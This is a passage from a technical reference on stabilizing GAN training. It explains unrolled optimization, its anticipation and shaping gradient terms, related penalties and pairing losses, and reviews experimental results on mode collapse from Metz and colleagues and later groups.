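Sun and colleagues found a similar trap in training. Their data formed two clusters, at 0 and 4, and at iteration 2,800 the standard GAN's samples were all near 0. The discriminator's score was about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, as in the lagging example, yet the samples stayed near 0. The GAN eventually escaped, and it escaped about three times as fast with the pairing loss. Wider networks also escaped sooner.

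On CIFAR-10, the pairing loss improved a plain convolutional GAN's FID from 49.1 to 33.8, but the gain shrank to about one point when the discriminator's slope was limited. On another image set, STL-10, it made the plain GAN slightly worse. The theorem guarantees a path to the right answer along which the loss never rises, but gradient descent may not find it.

### Where the problem stands

Huang and colleagues built their 2025 model R3GAN around the pairing loss. With $D$ as the raw score and $f$ as in the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator raises and the generator lowers

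$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[f\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The pairing loss provably does not always converge by itself, so it was combined with the gradient penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$. An experiment on Stacked MNIST used both penalties with each loss. Training with the standard loss was stable but still dropped modes, covering only 693 of the 1,000 combinations with a KL divergence of 0.93. The pairing loss covered all 1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.08.

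The final R3GAN, which has a more modern architecture, also covered all 1,000 combinations and reduced the divergence to 0.029. In the same comparison, the widely used StyleGAN2 covered 940. Several other models also reached 1,000, including GANs with different losses, so full coverage does not require the pairing loss.

Collapse remains a concern on natural images. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) call it "the central concern with adversarial training". They point out that FID combines realism and variety in one number, so a model that makes a few sharp, nearly identical images can still score well. They prefer to report recall, the fraction of the real data's range that the generator covers. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had the best FID in their comparison, 1.86, but its recall was 0.47. The diffusion model EDM had a similar FID, 1.96, and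 a recall of 0.62.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues advocate a rival, non-adversarial method that matches every training image to a nearby generated one, with a recall of 0.77. They also found low coverage in a model trained without a discriminator. This one-step consistency model, a relative of diffusion models, had a recall of 0.42. Changing the generator's architecture can also help. When they replaced the part of a StyleGAN2 variant that processes the noise, recall on animal faces rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

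Their CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out R3GAN. Huang and colleagues measured its recall on CIFAR-10 at 0.57, between the figures for StyleGAN-XL and EDM. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, its recall was 0.59, against about 0.63 for many diffusion models. They had not yet tested it on larger ImageNet images or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

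## How does unrolled optimization differentiate through the discriminator's future updates?

Most of the remedies so far change the loss, the networks or the penalties on them. Unrolled optimization can work by changing only how the generator's gradient is computed. In Metz and colleagues' method, the generator trains against a copy of the discriminator that has already been trained on the generator's current samples. The gradient also accounts for how different samples would have changed the copy's training.

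### The algorithm

Let $K$ be the number of unrolling steps and $\theta_D^k$ the copy's parameters after $k$ simulated updates. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Copy the discriminator, so that $\theta_D^0 = \theta_D$.
2. Train the copy for $K$ steps against the current generator, using $\theta_D^{k+1} = \theta_D^k + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_D} V(\theta_D^k, \theta_G)$. Record every intermediate result, and treat $\theta_G$ as a variable throughout.
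3. Evaluate the generator's loss against the trained copy. This is the surrogate loss, $V_K(\theta_D,\theta_G) = V(\theta_D^K, \theta_G)$.
4. Backpropagate from the surrogate loss to $\theta_G$, through the final scores and through all $K$ updates. Take one gradient step on $\theta_G$.
5. Discard the copy.
6. Take one ordinary gradient step on the real discriminator, starting from $\theta_D$.

"Unrolling" means writing out the loop of updates as one long computation, which standard software can differentiate through because each update is like a layer of a network. In this computation, a copy of the discriminator trains on the generator's samples in each of the $K$ updates, then scores them after the last update. In their experiments, Metz and colleagues simulated Adam instead of plain gradient steps. They used the same batch for all $K$ steps because drawing a new one each time made no significant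 difference.

Training the real discriminator $K$ times between generator steps differs from unrolling because the discriminator keeps all $K$ updates. With $K = 10$, the discriminator takes 1,000 steps for every 100 generator steps, compared with 100 under unrolling. The gradients also differ, because an ordinary generator update holds the trained discriminator fixed.

The simulated updates differ from the next $K$ rounds of real training because the discriminator's copy trains against a fixed generator, while the real generator updates after each discriminator step. As $K$ grows, the copy approaches the best discriminator for the current generator, which the real discriminator may never reach.

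Metz and colleagues gave only the generator this lookahead. The generator's true objective is to minimize a maximum, and simulating the discriminator's training brings the generator's loss closer to that maximum. The same argument doesn't apply to the discriminator's loss. They also noted that discriminators overpower generators more often than the reverse, so the extra information might help balance the two.

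### Earlier work on differentiating through training

Unrolling requires software that can differentiate a procedure that itself computes gradients. Pearlmutter and Siskind showed how to build such nested differentiation into a programming language in *Reverse-Mode AD in a Functional Framework* (2008). One use they gave was finding the value of one variable that minimizes a function's maximum over another. The GAN problem has this form.

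Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) applied the idea to neural networks in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*. They backpropagated through entire training runs to tune learning rates, the scale of the random initial weights and other settings. In one experiment, they tuned the training data itself. They started with ten blank images labelled 0 to 9 and adjusted every pixel so that a model trained on those images would do better on 10,000 real handwritten digits.

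An unrolled generator uses the same kind of gradient for the opposite purpose. Its samples also train another model, but its loss falls when that model learns less from them.

### The two terms of the gradient

The surrogate loss depends on $\theta_G$ directly and through the copy's parameters, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dV_K}{d\theta_G} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial V(\theta_D^K,\theta_G)}{\partial \theta_G}}_{\text{anticipation term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial V(\theta_D^K,\theta_G)}{\partial \theta_D^K}}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

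The anticipation term is the ordinary generator gradient, computed using the trained copy instead of the current discriminator and holding the copy's parameters fixed. The shaping term is the effect of the samples on the copy's parameters multiplied by the effect of those parameters on the loss.

Metz and colleagues argued that the shaping term discourages mode collapse. If the generator moves its samples towards a single point, the copy learns to give that point a lower score, which raises the surrogate loss. To test the term's contribution, they removed it by adding a stop-gradient between simulated updates.

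The copy's sensitivity to the generator, $S_k = d\theta_D^k/d\theta_G$, builds up over the simulated updates. Differentiating the update rule gives

$$S_{k+1} = (I + \eta H_k)\,S_k + \eta M_k, \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of $V$ with respect to the discriminator's parameters, and $M_k$ measures how a change in $\theta_G$ changes the discriminator's gradient. The first term carries forward the samples' effect on earlier updates, and the last adds their effect on the current one. Where $V$ curves downwards in the discriminator's parameters, the earlier effects fade if the steps are small enough.

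For two networks with a million parameters each, $S_K$ would have a trillion entries, but backpropagation never builds it. Backpropagation starts from the gradient of the final loss with respect to the copy's parameters and works backwards through the updates, keeping one vector of the discriminator's size. Each step back multiplies a second-derivative matrix by that vector, which software can do without forming the matrix.

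### From no unrolling to unlimited unrolling

With $K = 0$, the shaping term is zero because $S_0 = 0$. The copy hasn't trained on the samples yet, so changing them can't change its parameters. The surrogate loss is then the ordinary GAN loss.

The shaping term also vanishes as $K$ grows without limit if the copy converges to a maximum of $V$, because the derivative of $V$ with respect to the copy's parameters is zero there. Different samples would still produce a different copy, but a small change in the parameters at the maximum has no first-order effect on the loss. This is an instance of Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient with the maximizing value held fixed.

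With unlimited unrolling, the generator's gradient is the same as an ordinary generator's against a fully trained discriminator. Metz and colleagues describe every ordinary update as a partial collapse, but when the discriminator is fully trained, the update also follows the direction of steepest descent on the true loss. Both descriptions can be right, because the generator collapses only if it keeps updating against the same fixed discriminator.

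The shaping term vanishes only if the discriminator can reach a maximum, which it can't in the bilinear game $V = -\psi\theta$. After $K$ simulated steps, the discriminator's slope is $\psi - K\eta\theta$ and the shaping term is $K\eta\theta$, which grows with $K$ (calculated for this reference).

The generator must also minimize the same quantity that the discriminator maximizes, which it does not do with the non-saturating loss. In the earlier example, where the generator makes 40% A and the discriminator is optimal for that mix, the shaping term is zero for the original loss but about a third of the full gradient for the non-saturating loss (calculated for this reference). The limit is therefore less simple for most GANs, including those in Metz and colleagues' experiments with a column-by-column digit generator and with CIFAR-10, which used a non-saturating generator loss.

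Later theory also supports stopping at a finite $K$. *Minimax optimization with smooth algorithmic adversaries* analyzes a player who minimizes a loss against an opponent that runs an algorithm such as several steps of stochastic gradient ascent. It presents a method for this player that is guaranteed to make steady progress without cycling. In an unrolled GAN, however, each simulation starts from the latest real discriminator, so the surrogate loss changes from round to round. Progress on one round's surrogate loss therefore doesn't guarantee progress over training as a whole.

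### What one simulated step rewards

With $K = 1$ and a small learning rate, a first-order expansion gives

$$V_1 = V(\theta_D + \eta\nabla_{\theta_D}V,\; \theta_G) \;\approx\; V + \eta\,\|\nabla_{\theta_D} V\|^2$$

The added term is how much the discriminator's next step would raise $V$. Minimizing $V_1$ therefore pushes the generator toward samples from which the discriminator can learn little. Metz and colleagues wrote informally that the generator tries to make steps that the discriminator will "have a hard time responding to".

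The discriminator's gradient is small when generated samples match the data, because the discriminator then has nothing to learn. It is also small when the discriminator already separates real from generated samples perfectly, but the generator doesn't benefit from this case because $V$ is then high. A discriminator that is too simple to detect missing modes may have a small gradient while $V$ is low, and then neither term pushes the generator to restore those modes.

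In the bilinear game, the discriminator's gradient is $-\theta$, so the added term is $\eta\theta^2$. This term pulls the generator towards the data at 0, in proportion to its distance from 0. The full gradient is $-\psi + 2\eta\theta$. The anticipation and shaping terms each contribute half of the pull, and this equal split holds to first order for any smooth zero-sum loss.

This pull is enough to stop the cycling. The table gives the average change per step in the squared distance from the equilibrium when both players update simultaneously at a learning rate of 0.1 (calculated for this reference).

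| Generator's gradient | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1% |
| One simulated step, anticipation term only | 0% |
| One simulated step, both terms | −1% |
| Five simulated steps, both terms | −9% |

With only the anticipation term, the generator uses the slope that the discriminator is about to adopt. This makes the updates identical to alternating updates, which circle without growing or shrinking. Two simulated steps without the shaping term would have the same effect as one step with it.

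### Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty

Nagarajan and Kolter proposed adding nearly the same term to the generator's loss without simulating any updates. Their generator minimizes

$$V + \beta\,\|\nabla_{\theta_D} V\|^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The discriminator's loss does not change. In the Jacobian at the equilibrium, the generator's own block was zero in ordinary training. The penalty makes it negative, so it damps the generator's movement directly. Under conditions similar to those of their earlier theorem, they proved that the penalized WGAN converges locally for any positive $\beta$, and that the original GAN does so if $\beta$ stays below a limit set by the discriminator's curvature.

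Nagarajan and Kolter also derived the penalty by considering how the generator should respond to an optimal discriminator. Danskin's theorem implies that the response term in the generator's gradient is zero when the discriminator is optimal. Real discriminators rarely are, so they kept the term and evaluated it at the current discriminator. Calculating it exactly would require inverting the discriminator's matrix of second derivatives, so they replaced this matrix with a negative multiple of the identity, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction.

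The main practical difference from one-step unrolling is that the penalty's weight, $\beta$, can be large. In unrolling, the corresponding value is the simulated learning rate, typically about $10^{-4}$, and raising it makes the simulated training inaccurate. Nagarajan and Kolter compared their penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ with ten-step unrolling on the eight Gaussian clusters. The generator trained with the penalty quickly spread its samples over all the clusters, while the unrolled generator first explored a few and then gradually redistributed its samples.

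A penalty strength of 0.5 is 5,000 times a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, so the penalty no longer approximates a single unrolling step. This ratio is only a rough guide for Adam, whose step sizes depend little on the size of the gradient. Metz and colleagues had similarly suggested exaggerating the change that one unrolling step makes to the generator's gradient. They reported positive early results but said the idea needed more work.

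### An example with an exact solution

A small game shows how much each term contributes at each value of $K$. All the results for it are calculated for this reference. The loss is

$$V(\psi,\theta) = \theta\psi - \frac{c}{2}\psi^2$$

The generator chooses $\theta$ to lower $V$, and the discriminator chooses $\psi$ to raise it. This is the bilinear game with the sign of $\psi$ reversed and a friction term of strength $c$ added.

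For a given $\theta$, the discriminator's best choice is $\psi = \theta/c$. Call its distance from this value the lag, $\psi - \theta/c$. One simulated step changes $\psi$ to $\psi + \eta(\theta - c\psi)$, which multiplies the lag by $r = 1 - \eta c$. After $K$ steps,

$$\psi_K = \frac{\theta}{c} + r^K\,\text{lag}$$

The anticipation term is the derivative of $V$ with respect to $\theta$ at a fixed $\psi_K$, which is $\psi_K$ itself. To find the full gradient, rewrite the surrogate loss as

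$$V_K = \frac{\theta^2}{2c} - \frac{c}{2}\,r^{2K}\,\text{lag}^2$$

and differentiate it, remembering that the lag contains $\theta$. The results are

$$\text{anticipation term} = \frac{\theta}{c} + r^K\,\text{lag}, \qquad \text{full gradient} = \frac{\theta}{c} + r^{2K}\,\text{lag}$$

The first part, $\theta/c$, is the gradient against a fully trained discriminator. The rest is error caused by the lag. Backpropagating through $K$ steps therefore gives exactly the same gradient as simulating $2K$ steps without backpropagation. The error shrinks twice as fast with backpropagation because the surrogate loss is flat at the discriminator's best choice, so the loss depends only on the square of the lag.

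The two expressions differ by the shaping term, $-r^K(1-r^K)\,\text{lag}$. The table gives both expressions and the shaping term as multiples of the lag, for $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| $K$ | Error of the anticipation term alone | Error of the full gradient | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | −0.090 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.349 | −0.242 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.122 | −0.227 |
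| 50 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | −0.005 |

The shaping term is largest when $r^K = 1/2$, meaning the simulated training has removed half of the lag. At these settings, that happens between 6 and 7 steps, and the shaping term is then a quarter of the lag.

This can determine which way the generator moves. Suppose the generator has moved from −1 to 1, while the discriminator is still at its best choice for −1, so the lag is −2. A fully trained discriminator would give a gradient of 1, which moves the generator back towards 0. The ordinary gradient is −1, which pushes it farther out. With five simulated steps, the anticipation term alone is −0.18, still in the wrong direction, but the full gradient is 0.30, which moves the generator back towards 0.

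In the same game, Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty gives a gradient of $\theta/c + (1 - 2\beta c)\,\text{lag}$. Setting $\beta = 1/(2c)$ removes the error, whereas unrolling at $\eta = 0.1$ needs 22 steps to reduce it below 1%. A single $\beta$ is enough here because the discriminator has one parameter and so one curvature. A real discriminator's loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and a $\beta$ that suits the steep directions corrects little of the error in the gentle ones.

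The friction term in this example appears in both players' losses, whereas a penalty such as $R_1$ normally appears only in the discriminator's. If the generator's loss is just $\theta\psi$, its full gradient approaches $2\theta/c$ as $K$ grows, and half of that comes from the shaping term. In that case, ignoring the discriminator's response leaves an error in the gradient that increasing $K$ cannot remove.

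### How far the doubling generalizes

*Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) proves a general version of this result. For functions defined by an inner optimization, it compares the gradient that treats the inner solution as fixed with the one that backpropagates through the inner steps. For gradient descent on a strongly convex inner problem (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the error with backpropagation is close to the square of the error without it. For least-squares problems, $K$ steps with backpropagation match $2K$ steps without it, exactly as in the example.

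Backpropagation helps more when the inner training converges slowly. For an inner loss based on fourth powers, Ablin and colleagues found that the error after $t$ steps falls like $t^{-1.5}$ without backpropagation and like $t^{-3}$ with it. Ignoring constants, reducing the error a thousandfold takes 100 steps without backpropagation and 10 with it (calculated for this reference).

Backpropagating through the inner steps also helps when the inner gradients are noisy. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, noise keeps the inner solution from settling completely. The error stops falling at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$ without backpropagation and to $\eta$ with it. When $\eta$ is small, backpropagation can therefore reach an accuracy that extra inner steps alone cannot.

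Discriminators train on noisy batches, but neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, so these results are only suggestive for GANs. When the outer and inner losses differ, as they do with the non-saturating loss, the error with backpropagation falls only in proportion to the inner error, not to its square. In that case, the gradient without backpropagation doesn't approach the correct value.

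### Time and memory

According to Metz and colleagues, the main drawback of unrolling is that the computation for each training step rises linearly with $K$. Backpropagating through the simulated updates adds to this, and Ablin and colleagues cite a typical total of two to three times the computation of the updates alone. Ten unrolled steps therefore take about as much computation as 20 to 30 simulated steps without backpropagation. In the example above, 20 such steps would have given the same gradient.

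For inner problems that converge quickly, Ablin and colleagues therefore recommend taking more steps and not backpropagating through them. In one of their tests, which averaged several probability distributions, backpropagation needed fewer inner steps to reach a given accuracy but took longer overall. The shaping term is a better use of computing time when the discriminator learns slowly or noisily, or when the two networks' losses are not exact opposites.

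Backpropagation also requires storing the intermediate results of every simulated update, whereas without it each step can overwrite the previous one. For a discriminator with 25 million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, the parameters and Adam's two running averages take up 300 megabytes. Storing them for ten simulated steps takes about 3 gigabytes (calculated for this reference), and the network's internal activations at each step take additional memory.

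Maclaurin and colleagues faced a much larger version of this problem, since their training runs could last thousands of steps. One standard solution is checkpointing, which saves only some steps and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Maclaurin and colleagues instead ran training in reverse, recovering each state from the one after it and storing only the small amount of information that rounding would otherwise destroy. With a momentum setting of 0.9, this cut memory use by a factor of 200.

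Long unrolling can also make the gradient uninformative, which more memory can't fix. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a small network for 50 steps and plotted its final loss against the learning rate. At high learning rates, the gradient became so erratic that it no longer indicated the overall trend of the loss. To avoid this, they started with low learning rates and stopped tuning when the gradient began to grow.

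## What did the unrolling experiments show?

Metz and colleagues tested unrolling on five datasets, ranging from points on a plane to small photographs. Unrolling stopped the generator from rotating among modes on the simplest data, and it clearly increased the variety of the generator's output when the discriminator was very small. The gains were less certain with larger networks, and other groups had mixed results.

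### Stopping the rotation

The eight Gaussian clusters lay on a circle of radius 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so wide gaps separated them. Both networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 units in the generator and one hidden layer in the discriminator. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread its samples over all eight clusters and settled there, instead of rotating from cluster to cluster as it had without unrolling.

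A harder test used a generator that drew each digit image as a sequence of 28 columns. The generator was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence while keeping a memory of earlier steps, and the discriminator was a convolutional network that took the whole image as input. According to Metz and colleagues, all earlier successful GANs had paired networks with similar structures, and this mismatch made the two harder to balance. With 20 unrolling steps, the generator stopped collapsing and appeared to draw the full range of digits. Metz and colleagues judged this by looking at samples, which can reveal a total collapse but not a moderately uneven spread across digits.

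### Coverage on Stacked MNIST

Stacked MNIST has 1,000 digit combinations, which allows a more exact measurement. The table gives the average number of combinations covered and the KL divergence from an even spread, for discriminators a quarter and half the size of the generator. The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would typically vary if the experiment were repeated.

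| Unrolling steps | Combinations, quarter-size | KL, quarter-size | Combinations, half-size | KL, half-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 ± 20.7 | 5.99 ± 0.42 | 628.0 ± 140.9 | 2.58 ± 0.75 |
| 1 | 65.4 ± 34.8 | 5.91 ± 0.14 | 523.6 ± 55.8 | 2.44 ± 0.26 |
| 5 | 236.4 ± 63.3 | 4.67 ± 0.43 | 732.0 ± 45.0 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 10 | 327.2 ± 74.7 | 4.66 ± 0.46 | 817.4 ± 37.9 | 1.43 ± 0.12 |

Ten unrolling steps added about 297 combinations with the quarter-size discriminator, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. They added 189 with the half-size discriminator, only 1.3 times the standard error, so chance could explain that gain. Chance could also explain the half-size discriminator's apparent drop from 628 to 524 combinations with one step. The differences and standard-error comparisons were calculated for this reference.

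The extra combinations were also very unevenly represented. An even spread over nine or ten combinations would give the same KL divergence of 4.66, so the generator that covered 327 must have produced most of them rarely. With the half-size discriminator, ten unrolling steps raised the equivalent number of evenly spread combinations from about 76 to about 240 (also calculated for this reference).

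Metz and colleagues found that weaker discriminators benefited more from unrolling, and suggested that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity because the simulated discriminator can adapt to the generator's current errors. But going from the quarter-size to the half-size discriminator, without unrolling, raised coverage about twice as much as adding ten unrolling steps did. Even the half-size discriminator had only about 2,000 parameters, which is tiny for an image model.

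### Colours and photographs

A generator can cover every digit and still lose variety in a continuous property such as colour. To test for this, Metz and colleagues gave each MNIST digit a single colour drawn from a normal distribution and scaled the generator and discriminator together. They then extracted the colours of the generated digits and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distribution and that of the real digits' colours, where lower is better.

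| Unrolling steps | Quarter-size networks | Half-size networks | Full-size networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 ± 0.006 | 0.095 ± 0.011 | 0.034 ± 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.142 ± 0.028 | 0.119 ± 0.010 | 0.050 ± 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.055 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.075 ± 0.012 | 0.074 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.001 |

One unrolling step made the colours worse at all three sizes. Metz and colleagues suspected that it caused the networks to oscillate, but they didn't test this. In the bilinear game, a single simulated step damps the cycle instead, so that game is a poor guide here. Five steps improved on ordinary training at every size. Ten steps were no better than none for the quarter-size networks. Network size mattered more than unrolling, since the full-size networks without unrolling beat the smaller ones at every setting.

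On the last dataset, CIFAR-10, Metz and colleagues trained a more conventional convolutional GAN five times at each setting. The samples looked equally good with and without unrolling. To compare their variety, the team took training images and searched for the noise vector that made the generator reproduce each one most closely. A generator that has dropped a mode can't reproduce images from that mode well.

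The average squared error fell from 0.0231 ± 0.0024 without unrolling to 0.0181 ± 0.0018 with ten steps. One step gave 0.0195 and five gave 0.0200. The ten-step generators made the closest match for 61% of images, and those trained without unrolling did so for less than 1%. Every image was tested on the same few trained generators, so these percentages are weak evidence that new training runs would give the same ranking. The difference in average error is only about 1.7 times its uncertainty (calculated for this reference).

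A second measure, the distance between pairs of random samples, agreed with the first. A collapsed generator tends to produce unusually similar samples. Samples from the ordinary GAN were closer together on average than those in the real data, and this difference shrank as the number of unrolling steps increased.

### Past discriminators instead of future ones

On the eight clusters, Metz and colleagues also tried training the generator against several past discriminators as well as the current one. This might have stopped the generator from exploiting the current discriminator, with less computation than unrolling. Using the most recent discriminators together made training no more stable. With five discriminators saved at longer intervals, training became less stable as the intervals grew, and at long intervals the generator's samples left the plotted area.

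Their explanation is that a discriminator's scores are accurate only where it has had training examples. A saved discriminator no longer learns, so the generator can move to a region that the saved discriminator wrongly scores as real and stay there uncorrected. The newest discriminator then overcorrects, and the pair diverges. The memory penalties that reduced collapse in other experiments avoid this problem because the penalized discriminator keeps learning from new samples.

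### Removing the shaping term

The benefits described so far could come from anticipation alone, since the simulated discriminator is better trained than the real one. To test this, Metz and colleagues repeated the eight-cluster experiment with a stop-gradient that removed the shaping term.

The shaping term made no difference at first. When the generator and discriminator took turns updating, training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the term. Metz and colleagues suspected the problem was so simple that the discriminator nearly converged after every generator step, which would make the shaping term close to zero.

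They tested this by letting the generator take five steps for each discriminator step, so that the discriminator lagged behind. Training then needed five unrolling steps with the shaping term and ten without it. This supports their explanation and is the paper's only direct evidence that the generator gains from influencing the discriminator's learning as well as from predicting it.

The ratio of five to ten matches the quadratic example, in which $K$ steps with backpropagation give the same gradient as $2K$ without. The eight-cluster experiment also used the zero-sum loss, as that result requires. But the match is weak confirmation, for several reasons:

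- The first experiment gave a ratio of one. If three steps were necessary without the shaping term, the quadratic example predicts that two would be enough with it.
- The thresholds may be imprecise. If the team tested five and ten steps but nothing between, a true requirement of six would appear as ten.
- The quadratic result concerns the error in a gradient, whereas the experiment recorded whether training looked stable. Nothing guarantees that halving the number of steps has the same effect on both.
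- It is a single ratio from one toy dataset, and many other explanations would also predict that the shaping term helps a generator whose discriminator lags.

*Minimax optimization with smooth algorithmic adversaries* reports an independent comparison of training with and without the shaping term on the Dirac-GAN. Before each generator update, the discriminator restarted from a random slope between −0.1 and 0.1, then took ten gradient steps. The generator converged in both cases, but faster with the term. Calculations made for this reference from the paper's settings suggest that, near the equilibrium, the generator should converge exactly twice as fast with the term, halving its distance from the data in about 1,400 updates instead of 2,800.

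Restarting the discriminator stopped the cycling in this experiment, because the new slope doesn't depend on the generator's earlier positions. The shaping term affected only the speed. Metz and colleagues' method never resets the real discriminator, so this experiment tested a different algorithm from theirs. The restarting method also worked on eight Gaussian clusters, where it found every cluster in all ten runs.

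### Tests by other groups

Most published independent tests come from papers that proposed rival methods, whose developers had less reason to tune unrolling carefully. *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017) added a third network that maps images back to noise, and compared the result with an unrolled GAN. On Stacked MNIST, the unrolled GAN covered 48.7 combinations, while an ordinary DCGAN covered 99. On CIFAR-10, the unrolled GAN had a reconstruction error of 0.013, against 0.008 for DCGAN, the opposite of what Metz and colleagues found.

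Srivastava and colleagues used a standard DCGAN discriminator, which has about 4.3 million parameters in a later version of the experiment, whereas Metz and colleagues had deliberately used tiny discriminators in the original experiments. The unrolled GAN's low count therefore doesn't contradict the original result for weak discriminators, but it is evidence against the idea that unrolling reduces collapse in GANs generally.

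Srivastava and colleagues also tested five-step unrolling on artificial data. On a ring of eight clusters, it covered 7.6 on average, while the ordinary GAN covered one. But only 36% of its samples fell within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre, compared with 99% for the ordinary GAN, which put everything on a single cluster. On a grid of 25 clusters, unrolling raised coverage from 3.3 to 23.6, again with widely scattered samples. On ten clusters in a 1,200-dimensional space, it found none, while the ordinary GAN found 1.6.

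Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, proposed showing the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, so that it can detect a lack of variety directly. They copied the unrolled GAN's results from the two earlier papers, so theirs is not a third test of unrolling. They did rerun the ordinary GAN on both sets of networks, which gives a better baseline:

| Networks | Ordinary GAN, original | Ordinary GAN, rerun | Unrolled GAN | Packed GAN |
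|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-size discriminator | 30.6 | 78.5 ± 17.6 | 327.2 (10 steps) | 667.4 (4 samples) |
| Half-size discriminator | 628.0 | 487.7 ± 34.6 | 817.4 (10 steps) | 866.6 (3 samples) |
| DCGAN | 99.0 | 78.9 ± 6.5 | 48.7 | 1,000 (2 to 4 samples) |

Reruns of the ordinary GAN on Stacked MNIST used the two smaller discriminators and five times as much training as the original, with results averaged over 50 trials. The ordinary GAN still covered far fewer digit combinations than the ten-step unrolled GAN had. This strengthens the case for unrolling with small discriminators, including the half-size one, for which the original baseline was too noisy to support a firm conclusion. It also makes it less likely that ordinary training just needed more time.

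Rerunning the ordinary DCGAN makes it less clear that unrolling did poorly there. The rerun covered 79 combinations instead of the original's 99, and its KL divergence was 4.50 instead of 3.40. The unrolled GAN's divergence was 4.32, slightly better than the rerun's but worse than the original's. Packing covered all 1,000 combinations in every trial, and even with four samples it added only 0.3% to the discriminator's parameters. The packed GANs trained for longer on the two smaller discriminators, so those comparisons with unrolling are not entirely fair.

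*Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (Yadav, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often training collapsed on CIFAR-10. Its method extrapolates the generator's last step and trains the discriminator against the predicted generator, so the discriminator only anticipates the generator's next step. The paper compared this method with DCGAN and five-step unrolling, using five learning rates and five random seeds.

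| Method | Collapsed runs out of 25 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 20 | 35 |
| Unrolled GAN, with stop-gradient | 14 | 139 |
| Prediction step | 1 | 38 |

Unrolling collapsed six fewer times than DCGAN. By this report's calculation, chance would produce that difference about one time in eight if the runs were independent. Unrolling also took four times as long per epoch (one pass through the data). At the highest learning rate, both methods collapsed with every seed.

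The unrolled GAN in this comparison had no shaping term. Yadav and colleagues mention in a footnote that the version with the term collapsed on DCGAN, as did versions with fewer unrolling steps, but they give no numbers or explanation. Their footnote is the only independent report on the term in a standard image GAN. The term doesn't always cause collapse, since Metz and colleagues had trained a different convolutional GAN on the same images with the full gradient.

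Yadav and colleagues confirmed that unrolling recovers all eight clusters in the toy problem. With 100 clusters and batches of 64 samples, both unrolling and ordinary training failed. They suspected the batch size was to blame, since no batch could contain an example from every cluster.

### What replaced unrolling

*A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Jabbar, Li and Omar, 2020) listed unrolling among 17 ways to stabilize training, alongside gradient penalties, normalization and different learning rates for the two networks.

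Neither StyleGAN2 nor the 2025 model R3GAN unrolls its discriminator. StyleGAN2 stabilizes training with the $R_1$ penalty. It also gives the discriminator a measure of how much the samples in a batch differ, which encourages variety in a similar way to packing. Huang and colleagues point out that adding this measure to an earlier GAN raised its coverage of Stacked MNIST only from 857 combinations to 881. R3GAN drops the measure and relies on its pairing loss and two gradient penalties. It also uses a more modern architecture, and with these changes it improved on StyleGAN2's FID for 256×256 photographs of faces, from 3.78 to 2.75. Huang and colleagues compared R3GAN with VEEGAN and PacGAN on Stacked MNIST, but not with the unrolled GAN.

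The 2026 methods by Nowinowski and Krawiec and by Luo, Chen and Zhu also damp the networks' movement without simulating future discriminator updates. Penalties have a practical advantage over unrolling because they don't require more computation to account for more future steps.

Researchers have also differentiated through an opponent's updates in adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. An attacker adjusts an image for several gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the altered image. The usual method treats that image as fixed, so it has an anticipation term but no shaping term. *Minimax optimization with smooth algorithmic adversaries* restored the shaping term by backpropagating through ten attack steps. On MNIST, averaged over five runs, this made the classifier more accurate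 under attack than the usual method did. The experiment omitted the usual limit on the size of the changes because the theory doesn't cover it, and the paper leaves large-scale tests to future work.

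## Is the generator predicting the discriminator's learning or steering it?

An unrolled generator's gradient combines a prediction of what the discriminator will learn with a derivative of that learning with respect to the generator's samples, which lets the generator steer it. Researchers in multi-agent learning have studied the two parts separately. Their results suggest that steering adds something beyond prediction only when the two learners' losses are related in certain ways. Whether a GAN's losses are related in those ways depends on how its designer writes the generator's loss.

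### LookAhead and LOLA

In 2010, Zhang and Lesser proposed that each player in a game should predict the other's next gradient step and respond to the predicted result. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) named this method LookAhead. LookAhead treats the predicted step as fixed, so it has an anticipation term but no shaping term.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) differentiated through the other player's learning step. Their method, LOLA, gives each player a gradient that includes that player's effect on what the other learns. They use "opponent" for any other learner, including one with partly shared interests.

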